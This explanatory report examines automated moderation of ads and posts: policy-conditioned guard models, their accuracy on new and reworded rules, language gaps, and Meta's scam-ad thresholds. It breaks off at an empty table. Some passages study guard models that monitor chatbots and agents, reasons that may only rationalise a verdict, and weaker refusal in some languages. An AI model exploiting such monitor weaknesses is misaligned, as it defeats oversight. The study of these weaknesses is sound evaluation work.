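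Retraining can then narrow down why a classifier learned the wrong rule. The two BERT models in HateCheck had the same design but made different mistakes, which points to their training data. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* describes retraining an earlier model on sentences built from templates. Filling a template with a group of people made a hateful sentence, and filling it with an object such as a "black blanket" made a harmless one. Adding 69,000 such examples raised the model's score for detecting hate from 0.417 to 0.551, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The gain suggests the earlier training data lacked useful contrasts. A model that still failed after seeing many good contrast cases would more likely need a different design, or information that the text does not contain.

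Outside auditors can do only part of this. They can submit contrast cases as ads and ask experts to apply the published policy, but without the platform's training labels they cannot tell whether a classifier departs from its labellers' judgments or reproduces them.

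## Does giving the classifier the policy text close the gap?

A conventionally trained classifier is not given the written policy. A *policy-conditioned classifier* is a language model that receives the policy text with each item and applies the policy to the item. It does much better than a model with fixed categories on rules that neither was trained on. But it still misses many violations, and it cannot supply what the policy leaves out.

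### How the rule reaches the model

Most policy-conditioned classifiers are *guard models*, language models trained to judge whether text is unsafe or breaks a policy. Developers build them mainly to check users' messages to chatbots and the chatbots' replies, so most of the evidence comes from chatbot conversations, not ads.

Early guard models such as Llama Guard learned a fixed list of categories, including violence and self-harm. A platform can describe a new category in its instructions to the model, but Llama Guard adapts poorly to rules unlike the ones it learned.

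A classifier trained on examples of detailed rules does not necessarily read those rules when it judges content. *HALOGUARD 1.0* (2026) used 46 purpose-written policies with 2,940 subcategories to generate about 1.26 million training prompts. The finished model does not receive the policies, so adding a rule requires new examples and more training. It does well on the rules it has learned. Across seven tests, the smaller version missed 9.5 per cent of harmful prompts on average and flagged 4.3 per cent of harmless ones.

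BabelGuard, a policy-conditioned model from 2026, takes the rules and the item in a single input. It returns four lines: whether the item is safe overall, whether it breaks any of the supplied rules, which rule it breaks, and a reason of one to three sentences. The platform can change the policy by editing the text. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* offered ready-made teen safety policies that developers can supply to an existing model.

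### Four models and their training

That existing model is gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI announced it in two sizes in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), and both reason about a developer's policy before classifying an item. The design comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train that tool to label content under written policies.

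In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) started with about 500 handwritten rules for company chatbots, such as "Do not give discounts". They used language models to expand these to 5,000 rules, then combined and reworded them into 40,000 policies. Other models wrote conversations that followed or broke each policy, and GPT-4o labelled the conversations one rule at a time. They trained the classifier on 40,000 of these examples and 40,000 from ordinary safety datasets. None of the rules in the 543 test conversations appeared in training.

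BabelGuard's rules come from 17 laws, draft laws and guidelines on AI, covering 13 language settings. In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used language models to write requests that broke each rule and harmless requests on the same subject. Five models labelled every item, and the researchers kept only the items that at least four models labelled the same way. Some training examples came with several rules and some with none, so BabelGuard learned to pick out the relevant rule and to judge without one.

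SingGuard, from the Chinese company Ant Group, handles images as well as text, while gpt-oss-safeguard reads only text. This difference matters for ads. *SingGuard* (2026) describes about 2.5 million text examples and 600,000 with images. The team paired the same item with different policies and changed the correct answer to match. For instance, adding an exemption to a rule could turn a violation into permitted content. In its slowest mode, SingGuard checks the rules one by one and passes an item only if none matches.

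### Scores against fixed-category models

The table compares each model with the best competing fixed-category model on the same test. All scores are F1 except the last row, which gives accuracy.

| Policy-conditioned model | Test | Score | Best fixed-category competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard (8B) | New rules for chatbots | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| DynaGuard (8B) | Six standard safety tests | 0.81 | 0.82 |
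| BabelGuard (7B) | Violations in official-sounding language | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | Violations in official-sounding language | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| BabelGuard (7B) | Six standard multilingual tests | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | Six standard multilingual tests | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| SingGuard (8B) | Nine standard tests of text requests | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| SingGuard (slow mode) | Policies that change between items | 0.74 | 0.61 |

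The policy-conditioned models have a large advantage on unfamiliar or changed rules, but little or no advantage on standard categories of harm. A platform whose policy closely matches those categories would gain little accuracy by switching to them.

Part of the advantage comes from the design of the tests. In the BabelSafe comparison, only the policy-conditioned models received the rule, so the other models were in effect doing a different task. Hoover and colleagues did give Llama Guard 3 the new rules, as a custom category, but it still scored only 0.13.

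A model therefore needs both the text of a rule and practice in applying unfamiliar rules. Hoover and colleagues tested this with a small general-purpose model that scored 0.27 on the new rules. Training it on ordinary safety data raised the score to 0.33, while training it on their varied policies raised it to 0.75.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on several policies at once. The larger version got 46.3 per cent of the answers right and GPT-5, a much bigger model, got 43.2 per cent, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can do better on complex tasks.

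### How much the text adds

Zhao and colleagues separated the effect of giving BabelGuard a rule's text from the effect of training it on that rule. They left a random tenth of the rules out of the first round of training and tested the model on those rules, with and without their text. They then trained it on the omitted rules and tested it again. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Type of item | No training on the rule, no text | Text only | Text and training |
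|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded requests | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Official-sounding requests | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

Giving the model the policy text alone produced 44 to 68 per cent of the improvement that text and training produced together. It also reduced false alarms, so the model had not simply become stricter. But with the text alone, the model still missed 23 per cent of the plainly worded violations, 28 per cent of the official-sounding ones and 58 per cent of the violating chatbot answers. The last figure is the least certain, because individual human annotators agreed with the dataset's labels on only 73 per cent of the answers.

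After full training on all the rules, BabelGuard scored nearly as well when requests left out the policy text (0.95 and 0.88) as when they included it (0.97 and 0.90). A model can do well on a familiar policy largely from memory, so a high score doesn't show that it would follow an amended version.

*SingGuard* tested amended policies directly, with 500 items for each kind of change. SingGuard's training made it better than the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B at enforcing new bans, but no better at dropping old ones. When a new rule banned content that the standard policy allowed, SingGuard in slow mode caught 57 per cent of the newly banned items and Qwen3-VL-8B caught 38 per cent. When the policy no longer covered content that was normally forbidden, SingGuard was right on 72 per cent of items and Qwen3-VL-8B on 74 per cent.

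A platform whose classifier reads the policy text can enforce a new rule as soon as someone writes it, instead of after months of labelling and retraining. But it will probably miss more violations of the new rule than of the old ones until it has collected examples.

### What the policy leaves out

The rules in these tests were clearer than many real ones. Hoover and colleagues removed ambiguous rules from their data, and the people who checked 25 of the test conversations agreed on every one. But in Chou and colleagues' study, people applying Bluesky's one-sentence definition of "rude" regularly disagreed.

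Suppose a platform has the rule "Ads must not promote dangerous dieting", and someone submits this ad: "I lost 8 kilos in four weeks on one meal a day. Message me for the plan." One reviewer rejects it because losing weight that fast can be harmful. Another approves it because many healthy adults eat once a day and the ad only recounts the writer's own experience. Both verdicts are defensible because the rule doesn't define "dangerous" or "promote". A language model given this rule will fill in the definitions from its training and return a verdict.

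A fuller version of the policy (with invented limits) might read:

> Ads must not promote dangerous dieting. A diet is dangerous if the ad claims a weight loss of more than 1 kilogram a week or recommends fewer than 800 calories a day. A personal story counts as promotion if it offers a plan, product or service. Registered clinics may advertise supervised diets to adults.

The ad claims a loss of 2 kilograms a week and offers a plan. If the advertiser is not a registered clinic, the ad breaks the rule, and both reviewers should now reject it. The platform could equally have set the limit at 3 kilograms and allowed the ad. Someone has to choose the limit, even with a better model.

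The exception for clinics also shows why policy text may not be enough. The ad does not identify who placed it, and a clinic could be quoting a patient. The model needs the advertiser's registration status and, to apply the words "to adults", the age range the advertiser chose. If the platform sends only the ad's text, the model has to guess both.

Rules can also conflict. Suppose another rule on the same platform allows advertisers to share personal health experiences. One rule now prohibits the ad and another permits it, and neither states which takes priority. In the step-by-step explanations used to train SingGuard, an item is unsafe as soon as it matches one rule. A model trained this way may ignore a permission in a separate rule unless the prohibition mentions it as an exception. *SingGuard* acknowledges that ambiguous, incomplete or conflicting rules may lead to inconsistent judgments.

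### The same policy in different words

If a model applies the meaning of a policy, rewording the policy should not change the model's verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested this with general-purpose language models that judged records of AI agents' actions against a written safety policy.

The researchers rewrote the policy in three ways: restructuring sentences, replacing words with synonyms, and moving exceptions from the middle of the text to a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that the rewrites left the scope, exceptions, burden of proof and other conditions unchanged. Language models sometimes answer the same question differently, so the researchers also reran the original policy and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed without any rewriting.

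| Model | Verdicts that change on a rerun | Extra changes, all equivalent rewrites | Extra changes, exceptions moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 2.7 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 6.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 9.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 6.6 points |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points | −0.8 points |

Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on most of the smaller models. Some of the changed verdicts were in borderline cases, where some instability is understandable, but 18 to 43 per cent of all the changes Weng and colleagues observed were in clear cases judged under an equivalent policy.

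GPT-5.6-sol, the one large model in the test, was no more likely to change its verdict after a rewrite than on a rerun. This suggests that better models may largely solve the problem of wording, although one model is weak evidence. Its verdicts still changed on 6.3 per cent of reruns, so the same ad could pass one day and fail the next.

The models did respond to real changes in the policy. When a lenient version replaced a strict one, between 32 and 71 per cent of verdicts changed, all but one of them from unsafe to safe. But the smaller models also react to features of the policy text that carry no meaning.

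Two other papers tested how wording affects a model's verdicts. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that calling the model a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of a "senior AI safety evaluator" seemed to change how strict it was. The study relied mainly on one model and had no correct answers for comparison, so it cannot show which wording gave better verdicts. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reworded the instructions in the material under review and left the policy unchanged. For each general-purpose guard, the rate of changed verdicts was at most 1.4 points above its control. Rewording an item may therefore affect verdicts less than rewording the policy, but the two studies used different models and data.

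Weng and colleagues used short policies, but platforms' rules can have hundreds of clauses. The models also ranked differently when the team repeated the test with a second policy. A platform would therefore need to run this kind of test on its own rules, and repeat it after every edit to the text, even a minor one.

### Does the stated reason match the broken rule?

Unlike a classifier that returns only a score, a policy-conditioned classifier can name the rule that an item breaks. Zhao and colleagues tested whether BabelGuard named the right rule when it had three to six to choose from. It caught 96 per cent of the plainly worded violations and named the correct rule for 93 per cent. The figures were 92 and 88 per cent for official-sounding requests, and both were 43 per cent for chatbot answers. BabelGuard nearly always named the right rule for the violations it caught, and its main weakness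 was missing violations.

Three language models also graded BabelGuard's reasons, giving averages of 3.6 to 4.0 out of 5. These grades measure whether a reason fits the item and the rule, not whether it led to the verdict. BabelGuard writes its reason after its verdict, and it learned to write reasons from explanations by GPT-5, which had been told the correct verdict and asked to justify it.

SingGuard describes the same risk in its own model. Once the model has written "safe" or "unsafe", its reasoning may only justify that first word. To reduce this risk, the reinforcement learning stage excluded the first word and rewarded the final answer. Accuracy on changed policies rose from 71 to 74 per cent over that stage, but the training data changed too, so the gain may have another cause.

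Explanations can be useful even if they do not show how the model reached its verdict. Hoover and colleagues used DynaGuard to check whether a chatbot had followed its instructions. When DynaGuard found a failure, they gave its explanation to the chatbot and let it try again. The share of correct responses rose from 57.3 to 63.8 per cent, while three fixed-category guard models produced no improvement. DynaGuard must often have identified a real fault for the chatbot to correct it. An advertiser who receives a specific reason could use it to correct the ad or to disguise it.

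### Speed and price

A classifier takes time to read a policy and write out a reason. Zhao and colleagues timed several models on one Nvidia A100, a processor widely used for AI. The table adds a rough price per million items, assuming the processor costs $2 an hour to rent and handles one item at a time.

| Model | Seconds per item | Cost per million items |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B, fixed categories) | 0.11 | $60 |
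| BabelGuard (7B) | 1.5 | $800 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 13.3 | $7,400 |

A platform would pay less than this because it would process many items together, but the differences between the models would probably remain large. Maginative reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16 per cent of OpenAI's total computing power in some recent launches.

Price and delay are a stronger reason not to check every post than not to check every ad. At the prices above, running gpt-oss-safeguard on a billion posts a day would cost over $7 million daily, and a 13-second delay would be awkward for live comments. Checking an ad would cost less than one cent, and Meta already allows itself up to 24 hours to review one.

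A platform with a high volume of content can run a fast classifier on everything and send only the doubtful items to a slower model. SingGuard's hybrid mode does this within one model, giving a quick verdict and continuing to reason only if its confidence is low. Hybrid mode averaged 0.67 seconds per item, compared with 7.28 seconds in slow mode, and was almost as accurate on changed policies (73.8 per cent, compared with 74.2 per cent in slow mode).

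The saving depends on the fast step assigning low confidence to the ads it is likely to misjudge. A fast classifier with fixed categories may label an ad harmless with high confidence because it was never trained on the rule the ad breaks. The slower model then never receives the ad, even if the policy clearly forbids it.

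## Why do systems miss more in some languages?

A policy-conditioned classifier takes both the policy and the item as input, and either may be in a language the model handles badly. Automated systems generally miss more violations in languages where their developers had few labelled examples. But there are many exceptions, and in some tests the systems did worst in English.

### The same ads in English and Irish

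Shortly before Ireland's November 2024 general election, Global Witness submitted ads with false voting information to TikTok, 14 in English and 14 in Irish. Some claimed that people could vote on Facebook, or by post after the polls had closed. RTÉ's *TikTok approved Irish election disinformation ads* reports that TikTok approved three of the English ads and eight of the Irish ones, and later agreed that all of them broke its advertising rules. Jones, in *TikTok accused of failing to tackle election disinformation in Ireland*, reports that the ads used algospeak, and that TikTok had 1,498 moderators who could work in English and none who could in Irish.

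Global Witness concluded that TikTok had a blind spot for Irish. The miss rates were 21 per cent in English and 57 per cent in Irish, but with so few ads, chance could produce a difference this large.

Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce a gap this large between English and Irish ads. TikTok approved 11 of the 28 ads. If language made no difference, any 11 would be equally likely to be approved. There are 21,474,180 ways to choose 11 ads from 28. Three or fewer of the 11 are English in 1,289,652 of them (6 per cent), and three or fewer are Irish in just as many. The chance of a gap at least this large in either direction, known as the p-value, is therefore about 0.12. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they rule out chance.

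Global Witness seems to have used the same 14 videos in both languages, so a better test would compare each ad with its translation and count only the pairs that TikTok treated differently. The press reports give only totals, but the strongest evidence of a language gap would be if TikTok approved the Irish versions of all three English ads it approved, plus five others. The p-value would then be 0.06, still just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

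The Irish test suggests that language matters, as does the South African ad that Facebook rejected in English and Afrikaans but approved in Xhosa and Zulu. Larger experiments on individual models give firmer evidence, but they do not test any platform's ad review.

### Few examples, many of them translated

Labelled examples of abuse are expensive to collect because abuse is rare. In random samples of 30,000 tweets per language, Tonneau and colleagues found 58 hateful tweets in English and 32 in Portuguese. At those rates, a developer who wanted 5,000 hateful examples would have to pay people to read about 2.6 million English tweets or 4.7 million Portuguese ones. A language with few speakers online may not have enough posts or enough people to label them.

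Developers often machine-translate English examples to train classifiers for other languages. According to Sabadin and colleagues, two recent guard models, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, rely substantially on this method to cover 17 and 119 languages. It is cheap, but the label stays the same even if the translation turns a threat into a harmless remark. The examples also reflect how English speakers abuse each other, and speakers of other languages may do it differently.

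*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and finds mixed results for translation. LionGuard 2's developers reported that naively translated training data made their moderation classifier for Singapore worse. Another team instead translated each post into English and ran an English classifier on it, which beat multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. This approach uses the large amount of English training data, and the translation only has to preserve whatever makes the post a violation.

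Local terms of abuse often lose their hostile meaning in translation. In Kenya, for example, "madoadoa" is Swahili for spots or stains, but people have also used it for members of other ethnic groups whom they want to drive out of an area. Translated literally into English, a call to remove the "spots" could seem to be about cleaning. A training set translated from English is also unlikely to contain the word in its hostile sense.

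Poor coverage of a language can cause false alarms as well as misses. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) draws on interviews with 22 specialists in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. It cites cases where technology companies repeatedly failed to deal with ethnic hate speech in Swahili, and others where they wrongly removed Tamil news articles as dangerous speech.

### Five systems against native speakers

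Sabadin and colleagues compared automated systems with native speakers in eleven languages. They used HateCheck and its multilingual version. Native speakers wrote or checked the test sentences, so poor machine translation cannot explain the results. Each system had to distinguish implicit hate from harmless contrast cases.

The five systems, all openly available, were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, a small and a larger version of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard. The researchers measured how well each system ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones (its AUC, where 50 per cent is chance). For the word list, which gives no scores, they used balanced accuracy. They compared the result with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers who had labelled the same sentences when the test sets were new.

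Across five systems and eleven languages, the system was reliably worse than the native speakers in 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, by 6 to 55 percentage points. Three of the four exceptions were guard models in French, where the annotators' own labels were disputed, so the standard to match was low. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch.

The word list, a semi-automatic translation of an Italian list into more than fifty languages, failed in Hindi because of a difference in script. Its Hindi entries are in Devanagari, the standard script, but the test sentences are in Latin letters, as is much informal Hindi online. The list matched nothing, so it raised no false alarms and missed all of the implicit hate. In Arabic it also missed all of the implicit hate, and it flagged only 4 per cent of the harmless sentences. In English it missed 61 per cent of the hate and flagged 53 per cent of the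 harmless sentences.

People also switch languages mid-sentence, which makes classification harder. Sabadin and colleagues note that most safety tests contain no mixed-language text, so nobody knows much about the error rates on it.

The toxicity classifier was poorly calibrated, so the same score could mean different things in different languages. Its typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5 for both, it missed more of the implicit hate in French (54 per cent, compared with 25 per cent in Portuguese) but flagged fewer harmless sentences (42 per cent, compared with 58 per cent).

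A platform that chooses its threshold using English data and applies it to every language may therefore be much stricter in some languages than in others without intending to be. It could set a separate threshold for each language, but it would need labelled examples in each one. Even then, this classifier would remain poor, because its AUC was between 52 and 64 per cent in every language.

The guard models did better, but not in every language. The table gives their AUC in five of the eleven languages, with the native speakers' balanced accuracy for comparison.

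| Language | Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | Qwen3Guard (8B) | PolyGuard (7B) | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73% | 84% | 87% | 99% |
| Spanish | 67% | 81% | 82% | 93% |
| Polish | 59% | 77% | 79% | 95% |
| Arabic | 55% | 59% | 59% | 86% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 54% | 54% | 54% | 92% |

In nine languages, the larger models had an average AUC of 81 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the small one, but in Arabic and romanised Hindi they were hardly better than chance. The larger Qwen3Guard missed 9 to 24 per cent of the implicit hate in the nine languages, 63 per cent in Arabic and 77 per cent in romanised Hindi. A platform that switched to the larger model would improve its average performance but widen the gap between languages.

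A simple shortage of data does not explain this well. PolyGuard was trained on both Arabic and Hindi, and Tonneau and colleagues found almost as many tweets in Arabic as in Spanish. Software can also detect hate in romanised Hindi. The toxicity classifier missed only 19 per cent of the implicit hate, though it raised many false alarms.

PolyGuard's error rates are both high in Arabic, so moving the threshold would not solve the problem. The model flagged 69 per cent of the harmless Arabic sentences, more than in any other language, and missed 16 per cent of the implicit hate, compared with at most 6 per cent in the nine languages where it did well.

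These results call for caution because the experiment tested the three guard models outside their intended task, which is judging requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy. Each language also had only about 20 sentence templates for implicit hate, so the miss rates are imprecise. The researchers have ties to Tuteliq, which develops detection systems, and so have an interest in showing that existing systems fall short, but they did not test a Tuteliq product and have published the code and outputs. None of the eleven languages is low-resource in the strict sense, so the gaps for languages such as Amharic could well be larger.

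### Understanding the policy and understanding the content

If a policy-conditioned classifier makes a mistake in Swahili, it may have misunderstood the policy, the content or both. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in three conditions to try to separate these problems. The models were given a policy and content both in English, an English policy with content in an African language, or both in the African language.

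The content was short conversations between a user and a chatbot. The researchers started from questions that 155 doctors, teachers, religious leaders and other professionals in six African countries had written for a Google project. For each question, GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules on how a chatbot should answer. Other models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them.

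In one example, a user asks whether to become a pastor, because some young Nigerians believe pastors are rich. The policy forbids presenting the job as a path to quick wealth. The chatbot breaks this rule by suggesting that the user start a ministry, which "can be a lucrative venture if done correctly".

The researchers translated the policies and conversations with Google Translate and kept 2,307 test items in ten African languages. They scored the models with F1, which combines precision with recall (100 per cent minus the miss rate):

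F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 drops sharply if either precision or recall is low. A model with a precision of 90 per cent and a recall of 10 per cent has an F1 of 18, although the average of the two is 50. The table gives the F1 scores of seven of the models on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Both in English | English policy, African-language content | Both in the African language |
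|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (general-purpose) | 94.2 | 80.3 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 (general-purpose) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| DynaGuard (8B) | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

The larger gpt-oss-safeguard lost 14 F1 points when only the content changed language, and another 30 when the policy changed too. It seems to have had more trouble with a translated policy than with translated content. A score of 52 is very poor. If half the items are violations, as the design suggests, and F1 measures success at finding them, a program that flagged everything would score 67. Abdullahi and colleagues do not say how they calculated F1, so the score cannot be converted into a miss rate.

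This steep fall was unusual. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard lost only 7 points when the policy changed language, and DynaGuard gained 8. Of the 15 models, 11 did worse with a translated policy than with an English one, and 14 did worse when the content changed from English to an African language.

Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that safety training fitted the larger gpt-oss-safeguard too closely to English. The general-purpose model of the same size, which had no such training, fell by less but still lost 16 points when the policy changed language. Safety training is therefore at most part of the explanation.

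The scores also depend on translation quality, because the correct answers come from the English conversations. If Google Translate garbled the remark about a lucrative ministry, the chatbot might no longer break the rule in the translated conversation, and a model that passed it would be marked wrong. Policies were often harder to translate than conversations. In Igbo, an automatic quality score averaged 92 per cent for the conversations and 43 per cent for the policies. The researchers discarded every item in which either the policy or the conversation scored below 70 per cent, which removed three-quarters of the Igbo items.

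They chose that cut-off after native speakers of Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo had each checked 20 items. No native speaker checked the other six languages. The automatic score came from a language model, which may miss mistakes in smaller languages. The Ewe translations scored above 95 per cent on average, yet with an English policy the models Abdullahi and colleagues compared got 41 per cent of the Ewe items wrong, against only 19 per cent of the Swahili ones. The models may understand Ewe badly, or the translation scores may be too high.

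The second condition applies to a platform whose written policy is in English. Most of these models would do better if the platform left the policy in English, but would still make more mistakes than on English content. The size of the loss could be quite different for ads than for conversations with a chatbot.

### Moderators by language

Human reviewers can correct some of these mistakes, and their decisions can become new training examples. If no reviewer understands a language, the software's mistakes in that language are likely to persist.

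TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the European Union in the first half of 2024, but none dedicated to Irish or Maltese (Kroet, 2024). It could still say it covered at least one official language of every member state, because English is official in both Ireland and Malta. By the first half of 2026, the number of moderators had fallen to 3,738, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). Social Media Today reports that TikTok made 94.1 per cent of its removals in that period without human review.

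Widely spoken languages can be short of moderators too. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which software ranks tweets and moderators review the most suspicious ones first. From the number of moderators Twitter had reported for each language, they estimated how much engagement with hateful tweets those moderators could prevent. English, French and German moderators could prevent a meaningful share, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese were "effectively unmoderated". About 1,000 moderators could achieve a large reduction in German, but Arabic would need at least ten times as many. This is partly because there are far more Arabic tweets and partly because the software ranks them less well.

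Staffing can be a problem even in languages with plenty of training data, such as Spanish and Portuguese. The moderator counts date from autumn 2023, after Twitter had cut its workforce, so they probably understate how many moderators it had when the tweets appeared a year earlier.

European law requires the largest platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the reports for the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages and X covered seven. TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat gave figures by country instead. A figure for Ireland would mostly reflect content in English, so it could hide very poor accuracy in Irish.

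Staffing figures are also hard to compare. Platforms may count one moderator under several languages, and Meta listed all of its moderators as proficient in English. Some of Meta's Spanish and Portuguese moderators also handle content from outside the EU.

### When English does worse

A shortage of data doesn't fully explain the differences, because English, which has the most data, doesn't always have the lowest miss rate. Tonneau and colleagues found that hate speech classifiers did worst in non-European languages, as expected, but also did worse in English than in several other European languages. In the UbuntuGuard test, PolyGuard and another multilingual guard model, CultureGuard, missed more violations in English than in the African languages.

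Removals on Twitter show no clear pattern by language. Five months after posting, 26 per cent of the hateful English tweets had disappeared, compared with 22 per cent in Arabic, 16 per cent in German and 9 per cent in Portuguese. Tonneau and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the eight languages, but with at most 181 hateful tweets in each sample, they could have detected only a large one.

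Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence about chatbots in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, which tested language models in ten languages. Of the 61 configurations tested, each a model with particular settings, 22 refused harmful requests less reliably in English than in low-resource languages. Twenty of the 22 were versions of Grok or DeepSeek, so this is better evidence about those two model families than about models in general. It also may not apply to classifiers, because refusing a request is a different task from reviewing an ad.

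Zhang and colleagues found that only 2.2 per cent of Grok's responses showed signs that it had not understood the request, too few to explain why it seemed safer in Swahili.

The ad tests include many misses in English. Facebook approved all three English ads in the Norwegian test, nine of ten in the first South African test and, after edits, all ten in the Kenyan test. Whatever caused the South African misses in English could also have caused those in Xhosa and Zulu. An approval in a low-resource language is therefore weak evidence of a language problem unless the platform rejects the same ad in English.

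## When does a platform suspect a violation and still let it run?

A platform can approve an ad that its software rates as a probable violation, because scoring an ad and acting on the score are separate steps. In November 2025, Reuters described internal Meta documents on how the company handled suspected fraud. The Pulitzer Prizes has republished the investigation in full.

### Suspected scammers who could keep advertising

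Meta's software estimates how likely an advertiser is to be committing fraud. According to the documents, the company banned advertisers only when that estimate was at least 95 per cent. Probable scammers below that level could keep advertising, but Meta's "penalty bids" made them pay more to win auctions for ad space on Facebook. Meta would sell fewer scam ads but earn more from each, which offset some of the lost revenue.

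Meta did not always ban advertisers for repeated violations either. A small advertiser could keep its account until Meta had flagged it for financial fraud at least eight times, and some bigger spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being banned.

In the first half of 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted questionable advertisers from taking actions that would cost the company more than 0.15 per cent of its total revenue, or about $135 million. The manager in charge wrote "We have specific revenue guardrails", and noted that the limit included revenue lost when Meta blocked harmless ads by mistake.

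According to a document from November 2024, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with a higher legal risk, such as those impersonating a brand or a public figure. The $135 million is about 4 per cent of that. If the limit was strict, the team could have blocked only a small part of these ads, even if it made no mistakes. But Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue that came from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1 per cent in 2024 to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025. That cut is much larger than 0.15 per cent, so the limit on this team can't have applied to everything Meta did against scams.

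Some deceptive ads ran because no rule covered them. Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff found that only 23 per cent violated its policies. The rest, which included promotions for fake concert tickets, broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". A classifier that applied the written policy perfectly would have passed them.

### Meta's reply

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". A longer statement, quoted by Cavaglieri in *Leaked Meta documents predicted 10% of its revenue came from scam ads*, objects that they show Meta's efforts to measure the problem and not the full range of what it did about it. Stone also made several specific points:

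- The 0.15 per cent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.
- Penalty bids were meant to reduce scam advertising, and in tests both scam reports and ad revenue fell, the latter slightly.
- The estimate of 10.1 per cent was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads.
- Meta does not have a policy of acting only when regulators force it to.
- User reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months, and Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025.

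The article records no denial of the 95 per cent threshold or the strike limits.

Stone declined to give a corrected revenue figure, but another Meta manager later did. The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026) reports that Rima Amin told an advertising conference that real scams "might" have produced 3 to 4 per cent of revenue in 2024, which would be $5 billion to $7 billion. Amin said the higher estimate had also counted suspicious ads that were not conclusively fraudulent and legitimate ads that scammers seemed to have copied.

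The fall in user reports is weaker evidence than it looks, and Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questions how much to celebrate it. In 2023, according to another of the documents, Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of valid reports about fraudsters messaging users. Those reports concerned messages rather than ads, but people who get no response may stop reporting both.

### How costs determine the threshold

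A calculation shows what a 95 per cent threshold implies. Suppose the software estimates a probability p that an advertiser is fraudulent. Call the cost of a false alarm (banning an honest advertiser) C_FA, and the cost of a miss (not banning a fraudster) C_M.

If the platform bans the advertiser, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_M. A ban is therefore the cheaper choice when

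p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_FA

Adding p × C_FA to both sides and dividing by C_FA + C_M gives the threshold:

p > C_FA ÷ (C_FA + C_M)

If a wrongful ban and a missed fraudster are equally bad, the platform should act once the estimated probability of fraud reaches 50 per cent. A threshold of 95 per cent is right only if a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as a missed fraudster, since 19 ÷ (19 + 1) = 0.95. There is no evidence in the Reuters articles that Meta calculated its threshold this way, but its choice implies that weighting if the formula's assumptions hold.

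An invented platform has 10,000 advertisers, of whom 500 are fraudulent. Its software gives 100 advertisers a score of 0.98, another 100 a score of 0.9, 200 a score of 0.7, 200 a score of 0.4 and the rest about 0.01. The scores are accurate, so 70 per cent of the advertisers with a score of 0.7 are fraudulent. The last two columns give a weighted total of all mistakes, with each miss counted as 1.

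| Threshold | Fraudsters banned | Fraudsters missed | Honest advertisers banned | Total cost if a wrongful ban costs 19 | Total cost if a wrongful ban costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
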